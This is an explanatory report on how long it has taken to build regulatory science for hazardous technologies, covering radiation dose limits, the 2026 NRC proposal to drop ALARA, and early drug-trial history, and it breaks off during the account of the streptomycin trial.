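# How long it has taken to build regulatory science for hazardous technologies

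## What regulatory science consists of and how its growth is dated

Regulatory science is the body of methods, data and standards that an authority uses to decide whether a hazardous product or activity is acceptable. Examples include the limit on a radiographer's yearly dose of X-rays, the controlled trial that a company must run before it sells a new medicine, and the load that an aircraft wing must bear before the design may carry passengers. Every hazardous technology starts without this knowledge, and for some it has taken a very long time to develop. How long it usually takes is now a practical question for artificial intelligence.

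Regulatory science was practised before it had a name. Nerlich (2014) traces the term back to a 1986 book on cancer policy by Mark Rushefsky. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, then used it in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) to name a distinct kind of science. Definitions still vary. The Institute of Medicine's *Defining Regulatory Science* (2011) reported that no US regulator had issued an official one, and recorded the complaint of a medical journal editor, Jeffrey Drazen, that "it's not as hard a science as we would like." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since defined the term narrowly, in its *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science*, as the development of new tools, standards and approaches for assessing the products it regulates. The definition above is wider because a test protects people only when an authority uses it to make a decision.

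### A decision by a deadline

In the United States, much of this science grew out of laws. Jasanoff (2021), in *Back from the Brink*, describes a barrage of laws on radiation, air pollution, untested drugs and other hazards that made expensive information a precondition for many kinds of business. Firms therefore had to produce data for agencies to judge.

*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) contrasts how scientists judge data in research and in regulatory agencies. A research scientist answers to professional peers, has no timetable, and can accept a doubtful study, reject it or wait for more data. A scientist in a regulatory agency answers to Congress, the courts and the media, often works from unpublished studies, and can only accept or reject a doubtful study. A University of Colorado comparison puts the time allowed to agency scientists at anywhere from 90 days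 to two to four years. Jasanoff calls the two kinds of science ideal types and concedes that real work seldom fits neatly into either.

Her own cases show that agencies do sometimes wait, though not always. When the FDA reviewed the sweetener aspartame, it convened a board of three scientists, who concluded that the question of brain tumours needed more testing. The agency overrode them and approved aspartame for certain tabletop uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did wait in the case of Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. Its staff judged Alar a significant cancer risk and wanted it off the market promptly, but an outside panel found all the animal studies flawed, so the EPA asked the manufacturer for new ones. Alar stayed on sale in the meantime. The new tests apparently confirmed the cancer finding, and the agency was harshly criticised in public for the delay. Waiting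 therefore has the same effect as permission when a product is already on the market, and as refusal when it needs approval first.

The decision must also survive in court. US administrative law requires an agency to have "substantial evidence", not certainty. In *Serviceable Truths*, Jasanoff (2015) connects this standard with her idea of a serviceable truth, which is knowledge good enough to pass scientific tests and support a reasoned decision without making the people at risk wait for "an impossible scientific certainty". Judges examine the agency's reasoning closely. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court faulted the agency for declining to regulate greenhouse gases without adequate reasons, and did not base its ruling on the strength of climate science. The Court held that if the uncertainty was too great for the EPA to make a judgement, the agency had to say so.

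Evidence used in regulation faces scrutiny that laboratory work rarely does. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, describes how rule-making takes knowledge claims apart and exposes their weak points, after which the regulator must rebuild a plausible scientific rationale. A measurement that satisfies specialists may still lack the written protocol and known margin of error that an opposing lawyer will ask about. Supplying these takes years, and the work seldom wins prizes.

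### Questions that science can state but not answer

Some of the evidence regulators would like is impractical to obtain. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. (The roentgen and the rem are older units, nearly equal for X-rays, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem.) If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by half of one per cent. This dose mattered because standard-setting bodies had already accepted about 170 millirems a year for groups of the public. Weinberg estimated that detecting so small a rise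 directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

Such numbers can be derived by comparing two groups of N mice, one irradiated and one not, with a spontaneous mutation rate p. Each group has about Np spontaneous mutations, and chance makes the difference between the groups vary by about √(2Np). If radiation increases mutations by a fraction d, the irradiated group has dNp more. For this increase to exceed z standard deviations, N must be larger than 2z²/(pd²), so detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many mice. Weinberg's figures follow the same rule. Raising the dose about thirtyfold, to five rems, reduces his requirement to some 10 million mice, roughly a nine-hundredth of the original number. Even then, the result would apply to mice, and extending it to people would require further argument.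 Finding no effect would not prove the dose harmless either, since there could still be an effect too small to detect.

Very rare accidents raise a similar difficulty. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the failure rates of components, and get roughly one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure by observation would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Nor can anyone show that the analysts have considered every way a reactor can fail. Common accidents are easier to predict. In his 1985 essay *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg remarked that one could predict the next year's car deaths very well but serious reactor accidents hardly at all. He also considered how a particular individual will behave to be a trans-scientific question, citing President Kennedy's need to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis. Inspectors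 face the same problem when the government they are inspecting may be lying.

Weinberg called the result the regulator's dilemma. Scientists could identify what caused smog in Los Angeles, and a regulator could act on that. They could not determine how much cancer radiation causes at 10 per cent of the background level, yet the regulator was expected by law to regulate that too. Engineering can sometimes get around this problem. By 1972, Weinberg reported, builders could make reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original rules allowed. The authorities were therefore lowering the standards, relying more on what engineers could achieve than on anything biologists had measured.

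Weinberg wanted scientists to declare where science ends and to leave the remaining questions to politics or to formal hearings with opposing sides. Jasanoff doubted that anyone could draw that line neutrally, because the parties to a dispute over carcinogens use terms such as "trans-science" to claim the right to interpret the evidence for themselves. She also thought courtroom methods were a poor way to settle technical disputes. In her 1993 comparison, the adversarial review of Alar ended in mistrust. By contrast, a panel on sulfites, which are food preservatives, heard testimony from anyone who wanted to give it and changed its advice, and the resulting partial ban passed without serious opposition. The EPA's scientific advisers also came to accept its ozone standard once the agency let them discuss what counts as an adverse health effect. Four cases are weak support for a general rule,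 and Jasanoff acknowledges that the EPA had improved its ozone analysis by the second round.

In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, printed under Weinberg's title, *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader asked for a distinction between questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. This distinction is more useful for dating the growth of regulatory science. Questions of the second kind are answered when somebody invents the necessary instrument or method, and money may speed that up. Money does much less to settle disputes over how much risk people should tolerate, which end when enough of the parties agree on a number. Most regulatory science needs both the instrument or method and the agreement, and they can arrive many years apart.

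### Five milestones

Five events mark the growth of a regulatory science, and a kitchen scale is enough to explain them. If the scale reads ten grams heavy, it might spoil a cake at home, but in a shop every customer would pay for ten grams of food they didn't receive.

| Milestone | Definition | On the shop counter |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised harm | The first published report that the technology injures people or could do so | A printed complaint that scales are cheating customers (an injury to the purse only) |
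| Agreed measure | A unit or test that independent parties can repeat and that practitioners accept | A legal one-pound weight that anyone can set on the pan |
| Acceptance criterion | A published number or rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable results | The largest error a scale may show and stay in use |
| Binding power | A body's legal power to refuse, stop or inspect | An inspector's right to test the scale and take it out of service |
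| Working system | Measure, criterion and power in routine joint use by trained staff independent of the developer | Regular visits by trained inspectors who do not work for the scale's maker |

People tend to forget the last row. In January 1911 the federal Bureau of Standards sent investigators to shops in San Francisco. The Bureau's *National Investigation Relating to Weights and Measures* reported that the city had no inspection, no standard weights of its own for checking scales, and only one ordinance on the subject, which dealt with butter. California had no law to fill the gap, and the report called the city "totally unprotected". Shoppers lacked protection even though everyone there knew what a pound was and President John Adams had signed the first US weights and measures law more than a century earlier, on 2 March 1799 (Quality Digest, 2014).

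Seven years later, Holbrook's *Manual of Inspection and Information for Weights and Measures Officials* (1918) set out in one volume both the powers and duties of inspectors and the permitted errors for scales, milk bottles and berry baskets. The modern equivalent is *Handbook 44* (2025), published by the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its tolerances "fix the limit of allowable error", which is the simplest kind of acceptance criterion. Quality Digest's *How Do You Know You're Getting What You Pay For* (2022) describes how specially trained state or local inspectors now test and certify grocery scales.

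A working system keeps changing. The National Council on Weights and Measures adopted another round of amendments in July 2025, and its *Handbook 44* (2026) now covers electric-vehicle chargers as well as scales. What people measure can also change. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car's "crashworthiness", which in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The date given for an agreed measure is therefore the date of the first version that practitioners accepted, even if it was later revised.

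The dates for statutes and tolerances are firm, because a statute has a signing date and a tolerance has a publication date. The dates for agreed measures and working systems rest on judgement and may be out by several years, because practitioners come to accept a measure gradually and there is no exact date on which inspection becomes routine.

### Where the clock starts

Build time means the years from first use, when a technology was first put to practical use, to a working system, unless another start is named. The choice of start makes a very large difference. For the American shop scale, Holbrook's manual is a generous end point, since a manual is not an inspectorate. Build time to that point is 119 years from the law of 1799 but seven from the San Francisco survey. The balance is an ancient device, so counting from first use gives several thousand years, which is not a useful figure.

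Even for a modern machine like the car, the possible starting dates are far apart. Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. According to Weidinger and colleagues, people at first blamed drivers for crashes and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act only in 1966, after Ralph Nader and others had campaigned for control of the vehicle itself. If the count starts at the first public demand for control, it starts much later for control of cars than for control of drivers.

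Latency, the time between an exposure and visible harm, can push the dates further apart. If an exposure takes twenty years to cause disease, the technology may be in use for two decades before anyone can report harm. In other cases, scientists publish a warning before anyone uses the technology.

This report usually counts from a technology's first use, because that date is often well recorded and marks when people begin to run the risk, whether or not they know it. However, this count includes years when nobody had noticed a problem or the technology was too rare to matter. Counting from when harm was recognised is fairer to regulators but easier to dispute, since historians can usually find an earlier warning.

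The milestones need not come in the order of the table. San Francisco had its pound long before it had an inspector. A legislature can also give an agency the power to ban unsafe products before anyone has a test for safety, and the agency must then improvise a criterion or leave the power unused. By definition, the working system comes after the measure, the criterion and the power, so its date depends on whichever of them comes last.

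### The cases

The comparison relies mostly on four technologies with long and detailed histories. Radiation protection required measuring a dose that nobody can feel. Drug regulators had to distinguish a medicine's effect from chance, since many patients recover anyway. Aircraft regulators had to approve a design before it carried passengers. Nuclear safeguards inspectors had to detect material that a government might be hiding from them. The comparison also includes five shorter cases. The work went slowly for steam boilers, reactor accidents and nanomaterials, and faster for recombinant DNA and the detection of nuclear tests.

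These nine technologies were chosen for their good records, so they are not a random sample. Others looking for precedents have chosen similar fields. The eight in Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* include civil aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear energy, nanoscience and genome editing, and the company's experts noted that strict testing before release often followed well-documented failures. Good records and famous disasters go together, so a list based on good records probably contains too many technologies whose disasters frightened the public into action. It probably also contains too few that never acquired a working system, since those have no end date to report and fewer historians study them.

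## Radiation protection: agreeing on a unit and a dose limit

Radiation protection is the set of units, dose limits and working rules that keep people from absorbing harmful amounts of X-rays or radiation from radioactive materials. Nobody can feel a dose, and a cancer it causes may take decades to appear. Scientists therefore had to agree on how to measure radiation before they could agree on a dose limit for workers.

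Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors across the world were using them within a year. Lambert, in *Radiation*, dates the first reports of injured eyes and skin to 1896. Thomas Edison made one of these reports. His assistant, Clarence Dally, developed such severe skin damage that he lost an arm, and died in 1904. The physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately held his left little finger in the beam over several days, damaged it badly, and published a warning.

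Practical advice came just as quickly. Malone, in *X-rays for medical imaging*, credits Wolfram Fuchs of Chicago with advising operators in 1896 to keep exposures short and the tube at least 30 centimetres from the body. Both rules were sound because dose is proportional to exposure time, and radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the dose to a quarter.

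William Rollins, a Boston dentist, proposed testing a tube's shielding by placing a photographic plate outside the tube. He considered the shielding adequate if the plate did not fog in seven minutes. Between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging physicians to use as little radiation as possible, but many ignored him. Some doctors blamed radiation burns on static electricity or the sensitivity of particular patients.

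### From reddened skin to the roentgen

Before 1928 the nearest thing to a common unit was the skin erythema dose, the amount of radiation that just reddens the skin. Doctors could see reddening without an instrument, but it was a poor measure of dose. It can take days or weeks to develop, and the dose needed to produce it depends on the patient, the part of the body, how fast the radiation arrives and how penetrating the rays are. Soft X-rays stop largely in the skin, while hard ones also irradiate the organs beneath, so two people with equally red skin could have received very different doses inside. The worst flaw for protection was that reddening could not be used to measure doses too low to injure the skin.

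The physicist Arthur Mutscheller nevertheless used it for the first influential limit, in 1925. From the strength of the X-rays and the hours worked, he estimated that doctors and technicians working behind shielding received about a tenth of an erythema dose a month. None of them showed signs of injury. He applied a safety factor of ten and proposed a "tolerance dose" of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. By Lambert's rough conversion, this is 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the average of 20 a year that most countries now allow workers. (The sievert, explained below, is the modern unit of dose.) Mutscheller had observed few people and had looked for injuries that appear early. His factor of ten was a round number that no experiment supported.

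The first International Congress of Radiology, held in London in 1925, set up a commission on measurement, which led to a better unit. The second congress, in Stockholm in 1928, adopted this unit, the roentgen, giving radiation protection an agreed measure 33 years after Röntgen discovered X-rays. X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and an instrument can collect the resulting charge between two electrified plates and measure it. One roentgen is the amount of X-rays that releases a fixed charge (one electrostatic unit) in a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure. Laboratories in different countries could build such instruments separately and compare their readings, which they could not do when they judged dose by the reddening of skin.

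The roentgen measures radiation by its effect on air, though, and applies only to X-rays and gamma rays. Later units measure the dose to the body. The gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. A dose in sieverts is the dose in grays multiplied by a weighting factor for the kind of radiation, which is 1 for X-rays and 20 for the alpha particles that radium emits. US regulations still use the rem, which is ten millisieverts.

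The second congress also founded the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the first international limit to 1934, when the committee set a tolerance dose of 0.2 roentgen a day. The conversion to modern units takes two steps:

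- 0.2 roentgen × 5 days × 50 weeks = 50 roentgens a year
- 50 roentgens × about 9.5 millisieverts per roentgen in soft tissue ≈ 475 millisieverts a year, or roughly 500

The committee's new limit in effect restated Mutscheller's figure in a better unit. A common estimate put the erythema dose at about 600 roentgens, and one hundredth of that is six roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day. (His limit comes to 700 millisieverts a year and the committee's to 500 because the first figure counts every day of the year and the second counts only working days.) Six years after practitioners had a reliable way to measure dose, they still knew little more about how much was harmful.

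### The radium dial painters

Some of the missing knowledge came from factories in New Jersey and elsewhere. During and after the First World War, young women there painted dials with luminous radium paint. They shaped their brushes to a point with their lips to work faster and earn more, and swallowed radium as they did so. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where it emits radiation for the rest of the person's life.

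In 1924 a New York dentist, Theodore Blum, described a jaw disease in former dial painters and blamed phosphorus. Harrison Martland, a local pathologist, recognised radium as the cause and began a study in 1925. Lambert reports that researchers eventually counted 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 women. Because bone cancer is rare, even a small group of patients could reveal the cause. A similar rise in a common cancer would have been much harder to notice.

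The dial painters also provided evidence for a limit on radium in the body. Researchers measured how much radium former workers still carried and looked for the amount below which nobody seemed ill. On that basis, a US committee set the "radium standard" in 1941 at 0.1 microcurie, about a ten-millionth of a gram. This was better evidence than Mutscheller had, because the researchers measured the radium in people's bodies years after they had swallowed it. But the standard still depended on the assumptions that a safe threshold existed and that people without visible injury were unharmed.

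### Wartime limits

The Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942 and soon employed thousands of people around radiation far more intense than any hospital's. It had no time to develop new limits. According to the National Academies, it kept the limit of 0.1 roentgen a day (about 250 millisieverts a year) that the US advisory committee had adopted in 1936, which was half the international limit. The criterion behind it began with reddened skin in X-ray clinics. For plutonium, which settles in bone as radium does, the project's scientists scaled their limit from the radium standard, which came from watch factories.

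The project added staff by training a new profession of "health physicists", who issued film badges and pocket dosimeters, surveyed work areas and kept records of each person's dose. They were the first to apply the measure and the limit together, every day, on an industrial scale. This was not yet a working system as defined in the previous section, because the health physicists worked for the organisation that was building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking them.

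### From a safe threshold to a proportional risk

Mutscheller and his successors assumed that the body could repair the damage from a small dose, so that harm began only above some threshold. Geneticists had reason to doubt this, because Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level.

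Scientists from the United States, Britain and Canada dropped the assumption at a meeting in Canada in 1949. Lambert calls this the essential change in the philosophy of radiation protection. The scientists concluded that "there may be some degree of risk at any level of exposure" and that doses should therefore be "as low as practicable". In 1954 the US committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" and accepted what is now called the linear no-threshold model. In this model, each additional unit of dose adds the same cancer risk, however small the total dose.

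The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, estimates that one millisievert a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent (reported in Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Over a 70-year life, the total dose is 70 millisieverts, so the model implies an extra risk of about 5 percentage points per sievert.

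That figure is hard to check at the dose it describes, for the same reason as in Weinberg's mouse example. By the same formula, with a background risk p of 0.20 and a relative increase d of 0.0175, detecting the effect at the 95 per cent level takes 2 × 1.96² / (0.20 × 0.0175²), or about 125,000 people in each group. Researchers would have to follow them all until death, and the two groups would have to match almost perfectly in smoking and everything else that causes cancer. At a quarter of the dose, each group would need 16 times as many people, or about two million.

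The new model also changed what a dose limit meant. Under the old assumption, scientists could in principle find the threshold and set the limit just below it. The new model implies that every limit permits some harm, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable in return for the benefits of radiation.

### The atomic bomb survivors

The main human evidence for the size of the risk comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American and Japanese researchers used Japan's 1950 census to assemble a group of about 120,000 people for the Life Span Study. About 94,000 had been in the two cities during the bombings, and the rest were residents who had been away. The researchers estimated individual doses for about 86,600 survivors, based on each person's position and shielding at the moment of the explosion. They then tracked deaths through Japan's family registers and compared death rates between survivors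 with high and low doses.

Leukaemia rose among the survivors within a few years, but a clear excess of solid tumours took ten years or more to appear. Survivors who had been children in 1945 did not reach the ages at which cancer is common until decades later. By 2003, after 53 years of follow-up, about 10,900 of the survivors with known doses had died of solid cancers. The researchers attributed some 530 of these deaths, about one in twenty, to radiation.

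Lambert thinks no other pollutant's limits rest on a study of this quality. Its main weakness, he points out, is that the survivors received their doses in an instant, and many of those doses were high, whereas a nuclear worker may accumulate a modest dose over a whole career. Applying the results to workers means assuming that a straight line drawn through the survivors' data continues down to small doses and holds for doses received slowly. Pappas mentions recent large studies of nuclear workers that also suggest a cancer risk at low doses. This supports the straight line, though epidemiologists can't rule out a somewhat different shape near zero.

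Latency had delayed earlier evidence too. By 1934 doctors had reported the deaths of more than 200 radiologists from cancers thought to be caused by radiation, yet that year's limit was still designed to prevent skin damage. Rollins had warned in the early 1900s against X-raying pregnant women, but the epidemiologist Alice Stewart did not publish a study linking such X-rays to leukaemia in their children until 1958. Medical authorities at first rejected her work as well. A later estimate attributed about 5 per cent of all childhood cancers to the practice, or about 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

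### The limit falls

The ICRP lowered the worker limit several times after the war. In 1950 it recommended 0.3 roentgen a week, about 150 millisieverts a year. In 1958 it adopted a formula for the total dose that a worker could have accumulated by a given age:

D = 5(N − 18)

Here D is the dose in rems and N is the worker's age in years. A worker aged 30 could have received at most 5 × 12 = 60 rems, or 600 millisieverts, since turning 18, an average of 50 millisieverts a year. The formula allowed workers whose earlier doses had been low to receive more than this in a single year, but a separate limit restricted them to three rems in any 13 weeks.

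| Year | Source of the limit | As written | Millisieverts a year (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Mutscheller's proposal | 1/100 of an erythema dose a month | 700 |
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 roentgen a day | 500 |
| 1936 | US committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 250 |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.3 roentgen a week | 150 |
| 1958 | ICRP | D = 5(N − 18) rems | 50 on average |
| 1990 | ICRP | 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years | 20 on average |

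Most of this fall came before the survivors' solid cancers had shown up in the statistics. The 1950 and 1958 cuts owed more to fear of genetic damage and to the growing number of people who would work with radiation. The survivor study had its largest effect on the 1990 cut, 45 years after the exposure. By then, longer follow-up and revised dose estimates had shown that the risk per unit of dose was several times higher than scientists had thought.

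Countries were free to ignore all these numbers, and the United States kept its limit at 50 millisieverts. When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it adopted most of what the ICRP had recommended in 1977. By then, the ICRP had lowered its recommended limit to 20 millisieverts.

### Volunteers first, inspectors later

The international body that issued these limits was tiny. Its first recommendations, in 1928, filled three and a half pages, and in its early years it suggested that radiation workers take up an outdoor hobby. The members were volunteers with other jobs, who met mainly at the radiology congresses. No congress took place between 1937 and 1950, so the committee did almost nothing while reactors and atomic bombs were first being built. It had no substantial funds until the Ford Foundation made a grant around 1960, and no full-time scientific secretary until shortly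 after that. By contrast, a single US agency, the Bureau of Radiological Health, had about 700 employees when the government divided it in 1971, according to the National Academies.

Malone also questions the early committee's independence. The 1928 recommendations came from a congress of radiologists and were, in his view, partly advocacy for the profession. They protected operators, and patients received much less attention.

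The committee also could not compel anyone to follow its advice. In the 1940s and 1950s, nearly every American shoe shop had an X-ray machine for looking at children's feet. Some machines delivered a roentgen a minute, so a child's foot could receive a radiation worker's daily limit (0.1 roentgen) in six seconds. The unit and the limit had existed for years, but hardly any laws applied them to shoe shops.

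Legal powers to regulate radiation came with nuclear energy. The US Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 created the Atomic Energy Commission and let it license and inspect users of radioactive materials. The agency published radiation standards in 1957, and Britain's first legal regulations followed in 1961. The build time was therefore 61 to 65 years, counting from the first medical use of X-rays in 1896.

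The US build time is longer, at 78 years, if a working system requires separate agencies to promote and regulate the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear energy until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a separate agency, the NRC. Even the shorter figure applies mainly to workers, as Britain did not regulate doses to medical patients until 1988.

### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

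A dose limit is only part of the acceptance criterion. Since the 1970s, US licensees have also had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty that grew out of the 1949 meeting. ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model. Under that model every dose carries some risk, so a dose just under the limit is still worth reducing when the cost is reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove this duty from its regulations.

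The NRC had already rejected this idea in August 2021, when it denied petitions to remove ALARA and raise the public's dose limit to the workers' level. The petitioners wanted these changes partly because they believed small doses may be beneficial. One commissioner wrote, in a vote the NRC published, that the agency should not weaken protection without convincing evidence that low doses are harmless.

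On 23 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to reform the NRC, directing it to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The order described them as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to AIP (the American Institute of Physics). Idaho National Laboratory then recommended dropping ALARA and raising the dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The Department of Energy abandoned ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, notes the law firm Pillsbury.

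On 1 July, the NRC (2026) announced a proposal that would change less than the laboratory wanted. It would keep the existing limits of 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. The NRC also kept the linear no-threshold model, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. In place of ALARA it proposed a "graded approach", in which fixed dose levels trigger progressively stricter measures. Operators would not have to reduce doses to the public below 0.25 millisieverts a year. Between 0.25 and 1, they could weigh the costs of a reduction against the benefits.

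One provision loosens the worker limit itself through a "planned occupational dose limit extension", under which a worker could receive 100 millisieverts in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC expects the extension to be used sparingly, for jobs such as refuelling a reactor. Like the 1958 formula, it keeps an average limit of 50 millisieverts a year but lets a worker exceed that in some years. The 100 millisieverts it would allow in one year is the maximum that the ICRP recommends over five years.

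#### The case for the change

The NRC's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective. In its view, ALARA leads to excessive caution at very low doses and leaves room for inconsistent enforcement. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. In his essay *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh argues that designers of new reactors need to know in advance what they must achieve. He has also linked the reforms to data centres' and industry's urgent demand for electricity.

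Some independent specialists agree with part of this. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reports an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker who wears full protective clothing and a respirator to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation.

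An alternative is to define "reasonable" with a number. AIP cites $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a reasonable cost. At the risk given above, 5 percentage points per sievert, one expected death corresponds to 2,000 person-rems, so this figure values a life at about $10 million, which is in the normal range for US safety regulation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered clarifying the word but decided against it because it thought the disputes would continue. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify the word and keep the duty.

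#### Whether doses would rise

The practical dispute is about what operators would do without the duty. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits because work in high-radiation areas is already slow and expensive, and the industry's trade association says the industry will keep reducing them. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, doubts that public doses will stay low without pressure from the regulator. Plants now aim to keep the public's dose from radioactive wastewater to 0.03 millisieverts a year. The proposal would require action only at 0.25 millisieverts, about eight times as much.

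The history of the worker limit gives the critics a good argument. The NRC once considered adopting the ICRP's lower limit of 20 millisieverts and decided against it, partly because workers were already receiving less than that. ALARA was in force at the time. Removing the ALARA duty would therefore remove part of the reason for leaving the limit at 50 millisieverts, and Higley told McDermott that the United States may then need to align with the international figure.

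A worker who received 50 millisieverts every year for 45 years would accumulate 2.25 sieverts, which adds about 11 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer at the slope used above. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, puts the extra lifetime risk of cancer at 20 per cent. His figure is higher probably in part because many people survive cancer. Either figure is far above the one death per 1,000 workers that the US workplace safety agency already considers significant. Hardly anyone receives such doses now, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists gives ALARA much of the credit. He wants the NRC to improve the rule, which in his reading has always allowed trade-offs between dose and cost.

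The expected savings are small for an industry in which, as Pappas notes, a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The NRC estimates that the industry would save $9.53 million a year and regulators just under $1 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, a nationwide increase of about 2,000 person-rems a year would cancel those savings. The agency's stronger argument is that clear rules would speed up the design of new reactors, but its estimate does not quantify that benefit.

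The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the comment period ended on 31 August. In August, Michigan Public reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that on 30 October the NRC completed a rule on licensing hearings under the same executive order. The radiation rule was still a proposal then, and ALARA remained a legal duty for NRC licensees.

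## Drug trials: telling a drug's effect from chance

Drug regulators never had to wait for a unit like the roentgen, because a pharmacist can weigh a dose to the milligram, but they had difficulty finding out what the dose did. Many sick people recover without treatment and some die despite the best treatment, so a doctor can't tell from one patient's improvement whether a drug helped. A randomised controlled trial addresses this problem by giving the drug to some patients, withholding it from similar ones, and comparing the two groups. British researchers published a convincing example in 1948, but US regulations did not state what counted as a good enough study until 1970.

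### Testimonials and expert opinion

The first federal drug law in the United States, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, let the government seize adulterated or misbranded medicines but did not require manufacturers to submit any evidence before selling a product. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a supposed cancer cure, that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false claims that it worked. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims of cures, but only if the seller intended to defraud the buyer.

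Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh, sold an extract of horsetail weed called Banbar as a treatment for diabetes (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Insulin had been saving diabetics' lives since the early 1920s, but some of them gave it up for Banbar. The FDA took Barlett to court in the mid-1930s. According to *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the agency's historian Suzanne Junod, Barlett produced letters from grateful customers, and his lawyer argued that a man who received such letters had no reason to doubt his product. Government officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The jury still found for Barlett, and Banbar stayed on the market until Congress changed the law in 1938.

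The jury had to decide whether Barlett was honest. The letters were reasonable evidence that he was, but they were nearly worthless as evidence that Banbar worked. Customers who die can't write letters, disappointed ones seldom do, and a patient who feels better for a few weeks tends to credit whatever he took last. The death certificates were more informative, but officials had selected them, and diabetics on insulin also died. To measure the harm, somebody would have had to compare Banbar's users with similar diabetics who took insulin.

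Expert opinion was a better guide to whether a drug worked than testimonials, but it was still not reliable enough. From 1905 the American Medical Association ran a council of respected specialists who evaluated drugs and awarded a seal to those they accepted. The council could reject absurd claims, but it had no money for clinical studies and no authority to demand them from manufacturers. Experts could also share a mistaken view for years. Sanocrysin, a gold compound, was a popular treatment for tuberculosis for about a decade from 1925. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes a 1931 test in Detroit in which doctors divided 24 patients into two closely matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which would get the gold. The other group, which received injections of distilled water, did better.

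The Detroit doctors flipped the coin only once, to assign treatments to two whole groups of patients. If one group was healthier in some way the doctors had not noticed, its treatment would look better than it was. Assigning each patient separately at random tends to spread such differences across both groups, and British researchers used this method to test the next important tuberculosis drug.

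### The streptomycin trial

A laboratory at Rutgers University in New Jersey isolated the antibiotic streptomycin in 1943, and it soon proved effective against tuberculosis in guinea pigs. The disease was killing about 25,000 people a year in Britain. In 1946 the government's Medical Research Council (MRC) began planning trials in patients.

Nearly everyone with tuberculous meningitis died, so every survivor was evidence for streptomycin, and the MRC tested it on those patients without a control group. But even very ill patients with tuberculosis of the lungs sometimes recovered without the drug, so the MRC needed a control group for them, which received only the existing treatment, bed rest. It chose patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, worsening disease in both lungs. Of these, 55 received streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone.

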